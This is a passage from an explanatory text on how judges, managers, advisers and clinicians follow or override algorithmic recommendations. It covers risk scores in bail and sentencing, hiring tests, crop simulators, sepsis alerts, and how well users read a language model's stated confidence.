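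The law had much less effect on how many people left jail. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, release rates for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. They rose by 4, from 63% to 67%. One reason for the difference is that many defendants can pay, so they go home whether or not the judge requires money. Judges also often overrode the recommendation, and the median judge released only 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. Stevenson, who was the first to study the reform, found in 2018 that judges drifted back towards their old habits.

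Partial protection from blame may not be enough to change a decision. In the example, if the recommendation had reduced the blame only to 80 points, the judge would still have lost 12 points by being lenient, and would still have demanded money. Protection may also vary from place to place. Albright found that judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, so the recommendation widened the gap in lenient decisions between Black and white defendants with the same risk score.

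### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges may also override a program because they have a different goal. In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began using risk scores when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. Defendants who scored below a cutoff received a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people just below the cutoff with otherwise similar people just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

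The scores therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative received one. The program also did not achieve its main aims. The overall rate of imprisonment for nonviolent offenders did not change, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. This shift should have reduced crime if the scores had helped judges identify the most dangerous people, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

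The defendants' age is a large part of the explanation. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the program gave them high scores. But judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less to blame. The chance of imprisonment for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

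If the only goal is to prevent reoffending, many of these overrides were mistakes. But a judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance may agree with the prediction and still reject the sentence it implies. Better predictions would not change that judge's mind. Stevenson and Doleac point out that earlier studies may have exaggerated how often judges misjudge risk by assuming that judges cared only about risk.

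The scores were also not very informative. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac could explain less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. The scores separated higher-risk groups from lower-risk ones, but it is unclear how much new information they gave judges.

Virginia introduced a separate score for sex offenders, which could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence. Defendants just above a cutoff received sentences 34% longer than defendants just below it, yet sentences for sex offenders as a whole became shorter once the score was in use. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends does a judge more harm than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges politically by letting them share the blame if an offender they released committed another crime. This explanation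 is a conjecture, and the number of sex offenders was fairly small, but it fits what happened in Kentucky.

### Judges whose overrides help

To test whether overrides make decisions more accurate, researchers must separate a judge's skill from leniency. A strict judge will see fewer released defendants reoffend, even if the judge is bad at predicting who will. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. The study examined bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges saw a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain.

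The comparison is incomplete because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this by using the fact that cases went to judges more or less at random. Suppose that strict judges release 60% of defendants with low risk scores, and 10% of those released miss court or are rearrested, while lenient judges release 90% and the figure is 13%. Since the judges see similar defendants, extending the trend gives an estimate of about 14% if everybody were released. Repeating this for different risk scores gives an estimate of how the algorithm would have done by itself.

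Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). On average, their overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

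The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage seems to have come from information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement, although the two groups had similar political affiliations and years of experience.

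The less accurate judges also reacted strongly to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants. This did not make their decisions more accurate. The reaction may have been an error of judgement, as Angelova and colleagues suggest, or such a case may have reminded judges how much blame they would face if someone they released was arrested for a similar crime.

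A second study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), separates these possibilities a little better. Judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal shortly afterwards. Their ability to predict crime is unlikely to have improved for only those few weeks. Anyone measuring success by how often judges followed the advice would have seen an improvement before elections, even though the number of defendants who missed court or were rearrested changed little.

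### Overrides inside firms

Managers' interests can differ from their employer's. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but recruiters could hire whomever they preferred.

The firms wanted people who would stay. The median worker left after 99 days, the first several weeks of which were paid training. Workers hired with the help of the test stayed substantially longer than those hired without it. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, green-rated workers had stayed 12 days longer than yellow-rated workers, who had stayed 18 days longer than red-rated workers.

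Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired a lower-rated applicant while a better-rated one went without a job. Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If they had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, their hires should have stayed longer. Hoffman and colleagues also found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour in the firms that measured it, which suggests that recruiters weren't choosing productive workers over loyal ones.

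Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge that their records did not include job offers, so a recruiter whose green applicants had all declined offers would appear to have ignored the test. Recruiters also chose how many exceptions to make, and those who made many may have differed in other ways.

Even if the exceptions were bad for the firms, they may not have been errors from the recruiter's point of view. Most recruiters did not manage the people they hired, so someone else had to deal with the vacancy when a worker left. A recruiter who liked an applicant, or wanted to fill a post quickly, had little to lose by ignoring a yellow rating.

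The Spanish clothing retailer Zara had a similar problem with the prices its managers set. Its software recommended markdowns during clearance sales, but managers could override them. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, uses data from seven clearance campaigns to study why managers deviated from the recommendations.

Easier-to-interpret feedback about revenue persuaded the managers who had ignored the software most to follow it more often, according to IESE Business School. The underlying calculations did not have to change. UCLA Anderson Review adds that managers for countries where Zara owned the shops increased their use of the recommendations only slightly. These managers had already begun to consider revenue.

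This makes private knowledge an unlikely explanation for many of the overrides. A manager who marked down coats because of an unusually warm winter would have had the same reason to do so after seeing the revenue figures. More likely, some managers were pursuing something other than revenue, or had not realised what their overrides cost.

Private knowledge does matter in some business decisions. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* summarises research at a large retailer, where managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model when it had little past data or conditions were very uncertain. They made forecasts worse when others pressured them or their incentives conflicted with accuracy. So a manager could be right to override the forecast for a new product but wrong to raise the forecast for an old one to please the sales team.

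### Fear of liability

Professionals often cite liability as a reason to be wary of AI. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 people: six in medicine, four in journalism, two in law and four in public health and welfare. Some were practitioners and others were researchers who had worked closely with them.

Interviewees worried about lawsuits, professional licences and their reputations, and many were unsure who would be responsible for a mistake. One said it could be the AI, the company that made it, the programmer or the doctor. An interviewee in medicine said that clinicians pay for expensive malpractice insurance and would not want "to be told what to do" by an algorithm unless someone also took the liability away.

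Some companies that sell AI to law firms promise to cover losses from its errors, but one interviewee explained that the lawyer is still responsible to the client. The State Bar of California and some courts have issued guidance on using AI, though interviewees thought regulation still lagged behind practice. A lawyer said that judges might avoid AI for fear that a bad decision would become a "political liability" in a later election. Following a recommendation seems to have given Kentucky's judges some protection, which suggests that who issues the advice matters. A judge can blame the legislature for a recommendation it wrote into law, but not for an answer from a chatbot the judge chose to consult.

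Fear of liability cannot fully explain the differences between professions. Lawyers use AI to search documents for evidence, even though they may face serious legal consequences if it misses something. Interviewees said doctors seldom used similar tools to review patients' histories. Lawyers may find the tools more useful, or clients may press them to keep costs down, but with only two interviewees in law, it is hard to tell. Interviews can also show that people worry about something without showing how much it affects their behaviour. Hundreds of thousands of American clinicians now use OpenEvidence every month, although nobody has settled who is liable for its mistakes.

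Doctors may also be blamed for ignoring AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, American adults acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. They were more likely to side against the radiologist if an AI had spotted the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too.

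This gives radiologists a reason to follow up whatever an AI flags, even if they think it is probably nothing. An unnecessary scan is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, while ignoring a warning that proves right leaves a record for the patient's lawyer to find. The result could be many more recalls for each extra cancer detected, as in the early mammography test. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another, so the effect in court may be larger or smaller.

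People outside medicine face similar pressure. Albright describes a school therapist who found it hard to imagine letting a student go after a program rated the student high risk. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed six people, and people called for the district attorney's removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

### Mandates, reasons and audits

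An organisation could make advice binding, which would prevent both good and bad overrides. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, this would have reduced the number of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested, but it would also have stopped the best 10% of judges from improving on the algorithm. In a later version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimated that strict adherence to the advice in Virginia would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much weight judges should give to a defendant's age, which a risk score cannot determine.

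Some of the more successful clinical systems required a reason for each override, which leaves the decision with the person. Kentucky's requirement was so loose that a judge could give the same two words in every case. A stricter rule would require the person to name a relevant fact that the program did not take into account. A judge could then cite a defendant's place in a drug treatment programme but not a general feeling that the defendant was dangerous. This rule would allow the kind of override that seems to help, though people can learn which reasons get accepted and may write those down whatever their real motive.

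Employers and courts can also audit overrides, but an audit that looks only at visible failures will make people more cautious. Suppose a judge releases 100 defendants against advice, and 30 are rearrested. The judge also detains 100 others against advice, 85 of whom would not have been rearrested if released. The judge has made 115 mistakes, but only the 30 rearrests appear in the records. A judge who wants a better audit result will release fewer people, even though most of the mistakes came from detaining too many. The judges who followed more advice to detain before elections were responding to similarly one-sided scrutiny from the public.

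A fairer audit would estimate both kinds of mistake, as Angelova and colleagues did. That requires many cases per person, assigned more or less at random. A court system or a large hospital may be able to meet these conditions, but a small clinic cannot. It could instead ask colleagues to review a random sample of decisions, including some where the person followed the advice, without telling them how the cases turned out. The reviewers would judge whether each decision was reasonable given what the person knew at the time.

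Leaving overrides unexamined is also risky. According to *Judging Risk*, a federal judge found that judges in Harris County, Texas, overrode the pretrial services department's recommendations to release defendants as much as 66% of the time. An appeals court agreed that the county's bail system was unconstitutional because judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

An organisation that can measure who overrides well could give those people more freedom to override. The best judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did not have more experience than the rest, so seniority would be a poor way to choose them. Organisations without such records can still try to make the blame for following bad advice and the blame for overriding good advice more equal. In the payoff table, a doctor who lost 50 points for either mistake would follow the program whenever it was more likely than not to be right,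 as the patient would want. Only promising to protect staff who follow the program would not achieve this, because it would reduce the loss from following bad advice but not the loss from overriding good advice. The doctor would then have even less reason to speak up when the program was wrong.

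## Human advisers between the software and the decision

Many people who never open a program still act on its output because someone else consults it for them. An intermediary, such as an agronomist or a nurse, may decide which cases are worth a consultation, enter the data, judge whether the answer is plausible, and explain it in terms the decision-maker can use. Intermediaries also lend the advice their credibility. A grower who doesn't trust a crop model may accept its advice from an agronomist who has been right before.

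Before decision support systems existed, specialists usually ran the models and took the results to managers. Developers of decision support systems wanted managers to run the models themselves, but McCown (2002) found that several agricultural projects had since gone back to having an expert run the simulator.

An adviser who learns a program can use it for many clients. The grower in the earlier example needed more than seven years to make up the time spent learning one. An agronomist who makes the same three decisions a year for each of 40 growers makes up that time in about ten weeks. Intermittent need also matters less for the agronomist, because most of the time at least one client has the problem the program addresses. These differences may help explain why all 33 advisers in the British study used some form of decision support, while half the farmers used none.

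### A crop simulator at the kitchen table

In 1991 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, moved a small group of scientists to Toowoomba in Queensland to build decision support systems for farmers. At a workshop, local farmers and their advisers showed little enthusiasm for more software. The group started a project called FARMSCAPE to find out why, and whether farmers could value a crop simulator if somebody else ran it for them.

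*The FARMSCAPE approach to farming systems research* describes how McCown, Carberry and colleagues introduced farmers to their simulator, APSIM. It uses data on soil, weather and management to calculate how a crop will grow. A farmer, the farmer's adviser and the researchers first agreed on a problem and studied one of the farmer's crops, measuring the water and nitrogen in the soil to the depth of the roots. When the researchers mentioned the simulator, farmers typically didn't mind them using it but couldn't see how it would help.

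The climate varied so much that one season's result was a poor guide to the next. The simulator became interesting once the field study was over, because the researchers could use it to repeat the study with another year's weather. They first checked whether it could reproduce the crop they had just measured, and most farmers would go no further until they had seen it do so.

The main session usually took place at the farmer's kitchen or dining table. The farmer asked questions such as what would happen with a different crop or sowing date, and a scientist ran the simulator with soil data from the farmer's field and decades of local rainfall records. The group discussed whether the answer was believable and what it meant for the farm, which usually led to another question. This let farmers try a strategy over many simulated seasons when testing it on the farm would have taken too long or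 risked too much money.

Many farmers also adopted the researchers' picture of the soil as a leaky bucket, which fills with rain and empties as the crop uses water. They wanted to know how much water their soil could hold and how much it held at the time. Some built or borrowed machines to take soil cores, and bought ovens and scales to measure the water in them.

McCown and colleagues quote a farmer who was interviewed ten years after the project. He described a season when his soil was moist to a depth of only 30 centimetres. His neighbours were spreading fertiliser and ploughing, ready to plant, but he waited because he wanted at least 60 to 70 centimetres of moist soil for sorghum and more for cotton. He said he liked being able to "walk away in confidence that you know that it's been calculated".

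By then hardly any of the farmers still measured soil water, according to *Farmers use intuition to reinvent analytic decision support* (2012). Instead, they estimated roughly how full the soil's water store was. Dalgliesh, Foale and McCown (2009), in *Re-inventing model-based decision support with Australian dryland farmers. 2*, found more variety, with some participants still using the researchers' complex techniques and others relying on simple rules.

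The interviews are good evidence that participants remembered and used the ideas, but weaker evidence that the simulator made farms more profitable or that the sessions worked better than a good course on soil water would have. Dalgliesh and colleagues did most of the interviews themselves, and they interviewed people who had taken part, without a comparison group. Growers also had more reason than usual to want help when the project started, because its early years were unusually dry and growers in the region were just beginning to plant cotton without irrigation.

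The participants may have been unusual too. Matthews, Schwarz and colleagues (2008) praised the project in *Wither agricultural DSS?* for changing what farmers did, but noted a concern that the farmers who adopt such tools tend to be the most innovative. They might have improved their methods anyway, and their neighbours might not follow them.

A later CSIRO study, summarised in ICT-AGRI-FOOD's *Computer Based Decision-making by Farmers and Advisors*, looked at whether use spreads from innovative farmers to more pragmatic ones. The findings were inconclusive, because some pragmatic farmers followed innovators and others did not. Hearing about another farmer's success seemed unlikely to be enough, since farmers wanted to see that the simulator matched conditions on their own land. Demonstrating this farm by farm is expensive.

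### Yield Prophet and the cost of the scientists' time

Suppose a FARMSCAPE session takes two scientists eight hours each, including preparation, at $90 an hour. The session then costs $1,440. In the earlier example, correcting a fertiliser dose that was 20% off was worth $8 per hectare, so a session that makes this correction covers its cost on 180 hectares. A large grain farm easily recovers the cost, especially if the farmer uses the lesson for ten years. But the scientists can visit only a few farms, and somebody has to pay them before the farmer knows whether the lesson will be useful.

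*Re-inventing model-based decision support with Australian dryland farmers. 4* (Hochman, van Rees and colleagues, 2009) called this level of effort "economically unsustainable". The team tried two cheaper ways to deliver the same help. One was to train and accredit commercial agronomists to run the sessions, starting with about ten. The other was Yield Prophet, the subscription service that CSIRO developed with the Birchip Cropping Group in Victoria.

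Yield Prophet began in 2003 as a monthly fax and went online in 2004 with 47 growers. Hunt, van Rees and colleagues report in *Yield Prophet* that the service covered 338 fields in 2005, with 236 growers and 38 consultants taking part. Subscribers requested 6,813 simulations that season, or about 20 per field, mostly in August and September, when they were deciding whether to add nitrogen.

For each request, the program simulates the crop up to the present day with the season's actual weather. It then simulates the rest of the season 100 times, once with the weather from each of the last 100 years. If the crop yields at least two tonnes per hectare in 70 of the 100 runs, the grower sees a 70% chance of reaching that yield. The range of simulated yields narrows as harvest approaches.

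The service took the scientist out of the discussion, but somebody still had to sample the soil, choose the right soil type from a library, and enter rainfall and management details. In 2005 the simulated yield was within half a tonne per hectare of the actual yield in 49% of fields overall and 68% of fields with properly measured soil. Part of the program's accuracy therefore depended on work that FARMSCAPE scientists had previously done or supervised.

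In the CSIRO study, some subscribers reported a high value and others only a small gain over their own experience. Subscribers used the service mainly for nitrogen decisions, and the study questioned whether these alone would justify a continuing subscription. CSIRO's *Yield Prophet* page cites the agency's own 2016 evaluation, which put the project's net present value at about $26.1 million. Such an estimate depends heavily on what growers would have done without the service, which is hard to know.

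Human advisers have continued to pass on its forecasts. In *RiskWi$e* (Ware, 2025), a local researcher explained to growers on South Australia's Eyre Peninsula that the season's early predictions had assumed crops would establish in May, but the rain did not come until early June. A grower who saw only the first forecast could have been badly misled. Hart Field-Site Group's *Hart Beat 70* (2025), a newsletter that carries the forecasts, tells readers to combine them with local knowledge because the model does not account for weeds, pests or disease.

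It is still unclear who should pay for this help. *Emerging consensus on desirable characteristics of tools to support farmers' management* (Hochman and Carberry, 2011) reports a survey of 23 people who developed, delivered or funded such tools in Australia. The respondents strongly agreed that a tool needs a support network of farmers, consultants and researchers, and a plan for when the research money runs out. Most resisted commercial delivery, but Hochman and Carberry thought public funding highly unlikely.

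### Crop Protection Online in Denmark

If farmers get a program's advice through other people, the number who use it themselves may greatly understate its influence. Crop Protection Online, a Danish program, uses thresholds for the amount of disease in a field to recommend whether to spray cereals and at what dose. About 3% of farmers, or 800 to 1,000 people, used it, and that share did not change for a decade. But advisers used it widely and spread many of its thresholds through newsletters.

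Danish farmers greatly reduced their fungicide use on cereals over 20 years. By about 2007, national use was close to the level that field trials suggested would result if every farmer followed the program's advice. This is consistent with the advice reaching far more than 3% of farmers.

But the match doesn't show that the program caused the fall. The Danish government had been trying to reduce pesticide use since the 1980s and taxed pesticides from the 1990s. Advisers could also have learned from the same field trials as the developers, in which case the program may mostly have recorded existing good practice.

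A match in the national total can also hide mistakes on individual farms. Suppose the program recommends a full dose on half the fields and nothing on the other half. If every farmer instead sprays half a dose everywhere, the total matches but no field gets the recommended treatment. A better test would compare how advisers' clients and farmers without advisers changed their doses after the developers revised a threshold.

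Hayman and Easdown (2002), in *An ecology of a DSS*, describe a similar history for WHEATMAN, an Australian program that helps with decisions about winter crops. Farmers and advisers contributed to its design from early on, yet at most 250 of about 4,500 farmers with computers used it directly. Hayman and Easdown nevertheless found that it had significantly changed the way many advisers structured their thinking and advice.

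### Advisers who do not need the program

Giving the job to an adviser helps only if the adviser consults the program. In 1999 a research institute in Aberdeen that was considering selling its land-use planning software hired a market research firm to survey potential customers. The firm sent questionnaires to 175 people at organisations such as land agencies, rural estates, utilities and local authorities. It did not approach ordinary farmers, because the developers did not think selling to them would be profitable.

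About 35% of those contacted replied to the survey reported by Matthews and colleagues. Of the respondents, 95% used personal judgement and 34% used outside services, almost always specialist consultants. Only three people used decision support software. Nine in ten respondents were very or fairly satisfied with what they had. Most of those who named a price would pay £500 to £1,000 for the software, much less than a consultant's analysis would cost. The team took this as a sign that consultants already met the need and had a credibility that the software lacked.

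The survey only partly supports that conclusion. Nearly half the respondents were land agents, who advise others themselves, so the low use of software shows that intermediaries can neglect it too. When the firm asked how respondents would like to receive the new system, 36% preferred software they could use themselves and only 10% wanted it through a consultancy. Respondents may have valued consultants' judgement and willingness to take responsibility without wanting them to operate a program.

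Swedish advisers varied just as much in their use of CropSAT, a free website that uses satellite images to show where a crop is thick or thin. The user sets a nitrogen rate for each of five levels of growth, and the site produces a file that controls the fertiliser spreader. Lundström and Lindblom (2018), in *Motivations and needs for adoption of the agricultural decision support system CropSAT*, interviewed 14 advisers and identified four approaches. Some did not use it, some used it only if they had to, some used it alone and told the farmer how to fertilise, and some worked through it with the farmer.

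The website made the advisers' job more complicated. They had to choose five rates for a field instead of recommending one average rate, and the satellite could show that a patch was thin but not whether more nitrogen would help it. The advisers asked for more support with these decisions. An intermediary can keep these difficulties from the farmer but still has to resolve them.

### The nurses who relayed Sepsis Watch alerts

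Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had nurses monitor Sepsis Watch, a program that used a machine-learning model to estimate the risk of sepsis for patients in the emergency department. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak et al., 2020) describes how nurses from the hospital's rapid response team checked the results on a tablet and telephoned the emergency doctor when a patient was at high risk. If the doctor agreed that the patient probably had sepsis, the nurse then tracked whether staff gave each part of the treatment on time.

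A nurse can filter out false alarms before they reach the doctor. Suppose a program flags 100 patients, of whom 25 have sepsis, roughly the share for the newer Epic model at Emory. The nurse checks their records and dismisses 60 of the 75 false alarms, but also 5 of the 25 real cases. The doctor gets 35 calls instead of 100 alerts, and more than half of the calls are about patients who have sepsis.

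Whether this helps patients depends on how the doctors respond. If they act on 40% of the real cases when alerts come straight to them, 10 patients benefit. If they act on 80% of the real cases the nurse calls about, 16 benefit. But if they act on only half of those, 10 benefit, the same number as without the nurse, who has spent five hours, at three minutes per record, saving the doctors some interruptions.

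Elish and Watkins (2020) observed and interviewed staff for *Repairing Innovation*, and found that making the calls useful took a lot of work the designers had not planned for. The nurses had not examined the patients they were calling doctors about, and could not explain the score that prompted the call. They looked through patients' records beforehand so they could answer questions, and learned when and how to raise the subject with a busy doctor. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because it mended the disruption the new tool had caused.

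The study explains how the advice reached doctors but doesn't show how many lives it saved. It also suggests that another hospital could get worse results from the same model if nobody there had the time or standing to make the calls.

### SUPPORT: when doctors had the advice and nothing changed

The strongest evidence against relying on intermediaries comes from SUPPORT, an American trial in the 1990s. It aimed to improve the care of very sick patients, who often received aggressive treatment they did not want. According to *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, the trial enrolled 2,652 patients in the intervention group and 2,152 in the control group at five teaching hospitals.

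Doctors in the intervention group received computer-based estimates of each patient's chance of surviving, along with predictions about disability and the result of resuscitation. Specially trained nurses did almost everything an intermediary could be expected to do. They found out what patients and families wanted, told the doctors, and arranged meetings between them.

None of the five main outcomes improved, according to GeriPal's *Legacy of SUPPORT 15 years later*. Doctors did not write do-not-resuscitate orders any earlier or know more about whether their patients wanted to be resuscitated. Patients spent as long in intensive care before they died, reported as much pain, and used as many hospital resources. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (1995) concluded that better communication might not be enough and that "more proactive and forceful measures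 may be needed".

The organisers later listed eleven possible reasons in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*. Doctors may have found the nurses too easy to ignore, and the whole approach may have been too polite. Other reasons were more fundamental. For example, improving decisions about individual patients may have been the wrong way to change how hospitals care for the dying. Because the trial tested the package as a whole, it cannot show which explanation is right.

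Doctors may also have learned little from the estimates. *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (Knaus, Harrell and colleagues, 1995) found that the model was about as good as doctors at distinguishing patients who would survive six months from those who would not. Combining the model's estimates with the doctors' own raised the area under the curve from 0.78 to 0.82. The improvement was real but small, and a doctor who already expects a patient to die may need more help starting the conversation than making the prediction.

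A later trial at the University of Pennsylvania sent a machine-learning model's predictions directly to clinicians, without an intermediary. The model identified cancer patients at high risk of dying within six months. Clinicians received a weekly list of these patients, a comparison of how often they and their colleagues discussed patients' wishes, and a text message on the morning of each appointment unless they opted out. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* reports that the share of appointments with high-risk patients that included a recorded conversation about their wishes rose from 3.6% to 15.2%.

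Unlike SUPPORT's reports, the prompts reached clinicians when they could act on them and specified one action. Even so, most appointments passed without a recorded conversation. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* found that, over a longer period, fewer patients received cancer drugs shortly before death, but it found no increase in hospice entry or decrease in hospital deaths. As in SUPPORT, clinicians received the predictions, but much of what happened at the end of life did not change.

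### Police officers who replaced the predictions

SUPPORT's nurses may have had too little influence, but an intermediary can also have so much that the software's advice doesn't reach the decision-maker. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) is based on a 31-month study of the Dutch police, who had introduced an algorithm to predict where and when crimes were likely. Intelligence officers had the job of explaining its predictions to police managers, who decided where to send patrols.

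At first the officers simply passed the predictions on. Managers wanted to know the reasons for the predictions, but neither they nor the officers could get these from the algorithm, so the officers began to supply explanations from their own knowledge of local crime. Eventually they chose which predictions to present and substituted their own judgement for the algorithm's.

This may have been reasonable policing, since the officers had information that the algorithm lacked. Waardenburg and colleagues did not test whether the algorithm or the officers predicted crime better. But a manager cannot judge how much to rely on the advice without knowing where it came from. The police may credit an algorithm that nobody followed for the officers' good predictions, or discard an algorithm that was right because the officers' predictions were bad.

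### AI advice through community health workers

Conversational AI could make intermediaries more useful where few people have access to a doctor or agronomist. *ASHABot* (Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot for community health workers in India, who visit families in their homes and have limited medical training. The workers asked it questions on WhatsApp. When it could not answer, it passed the question to their supervisors and could use their replies in future.

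The workers liked that they could ask basic or sensitive questions they hesitated to ask a supervisor. They also trusted the chatbot and treated it as an authority. The supervisors learned from the questions they received but worried about the extra work and being accountable for the answers. Ramjee and colleagues used interviews and usage logs, so the study does not show whether families received better care.

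Treating the chatbot as an authority could be a problem because health workers can filter out only the errors they recognise. Suppose the AI gives a wrong answer in 5 of 100 cases. An experienced nurse might catch 4 of them, but a worker who knows less than the AI might catch 1 and reject several correct answers. The other 4 errors then reach the family from someone they know and trust, who may not mention where the advice came from. A useful trial would compare families whose health worker had the AI with families whose health worker did not, and would record both what the AI advised and what the workers told the families.

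### Advisers' own interests

Some farm advisers work for companies that sell seed, fertiliser or pesticide. When the payoff curve is flat, they can recommend too much at little cost to the client. In the earlier fertiliser example, a grower who applied 120 kilograms per hectare instead of the best dose of 100 would lose only $8 of a $600 profit, while the dealer would sell 20% more. Yields vary so much with the weather that the grower could hardly notice the loss. It may even be a fair price for an adviser who is right about everything else, but other people bear any damage to nearby rivers.

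Independent advisers have a milder version of the same problem. An adviser who tells a client to skip a spray may lose that client if disease ruins the crop, but nobody is likely to notice an unnecessary spray. So advisers may pass on a program's advice to spray more readily than its advice not to. Fungicide use still fell in Denmark, although the government was also pressing farmers to spray less.

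Clients could guard against both problems by asking to see the program's recommendation alongside the adviser's. An adviser who departed from it would then have to give a reason. The Dutch police managers, for example, would have known when an officer had replaced a prediction. If clients also recorded the disagreements and their outcomes, they could eventually tell whether the adviser's changes were improvements. A single farmer would need many seasons to learn much this way, but an advisory service with hundreds of clients could do so in a few.

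## Confidence signals, abstention and feedback on results

To rely on advice selectively, a user needs a case-by-case indication of whether the tool is more likely to be right than they are. The tool's average accuracy doesn't provide this. In the 1,000-case example, the tool was right 90% of the time overall, but in only 160 of the 220 cases (73%) where it disagreed with the user.

Suppose the tool marked each answer "sure" or "unsure", and was right in 124 of the 130 disagreements marked "sure" but only 36 of the 90 marked "unsure". A user who followed the sure answers and otherwise kept their own would get 918 right. Copying the tool every time would give 900, and the discerning user, who could spot some of its errors, got 910.

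### Calibration of stated confidence

A tool's stated confidence is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Researchers usually measure how far a tool falls short of this by its expected calibration error. They sort its answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

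expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

The table shows three tools that answer the same ten questions. Each gets six right.

| Tool | Stated confidence and results | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---:|
| A | 90% on five questions (3 right), 60% on five (3 right) | ½ × 30 + ½ × 0 = 15 points |
| B | 60% on all ten questions (6 right) | 0 points |
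| C | 90% on five questions (5 right), 70% on five (1 right) | ½ × 10 + ½ × 50 = 30 points |

Tool B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence never changes, so it can't help anyone choose which answers to follow. Tool C has the worst calibration but is the most useful to someone who has learned that its "70%" usually means a wrong answer. Its confidence discriminates well, meaning it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with the area under the curve, as they did for the sepsis models. Here, that is how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

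Someone using a tool for the first time needs its confidence to be calibrated and discriminating, but ten questions are far too few to test either. Even a perfectly calibrated tool would get three or fewer of five answers given with 90% confidence right about 8% of the time.

### How users read a language model's confidence

A language model assigns a probability to its chosen answer relative to the alternatives, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well the text conveys that probability, using multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and trivia questions with a version of GPT-4o. Participants read each answer with the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

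The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with areas under the curve of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates did only slightly better than guessing, at about 0.59 to 0.60. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimate. The team deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and participants may reasonably have expected a better tool.

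In a second experiment, the explanations began with a phrase such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure" and varied in length. The phrases strongly affected how confident participants were in the answer. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the phrases to the model's internal probability, using only the responses where the two happened to match. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because most of them knew too little about the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, and the model would have been right 39%. A warning that the tool is probably wrong is useful only to someone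 who has a better answer or can get one. At work, people can often ask a colleague or postpone the decision, which participants could not do.

Current models are far more accurate than the ones in these experiments. That alone doesn't solve the problem, because a fluent explanation can read the same whether the model's internal probability for its answer was 95% or 55%.

### Consistency across repeated tries

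People often judge a model by trying a few questions, but a model that answers a question correctly once may fail the next time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between answering correctly once and doing so reliably. They used 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four closely related versions. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

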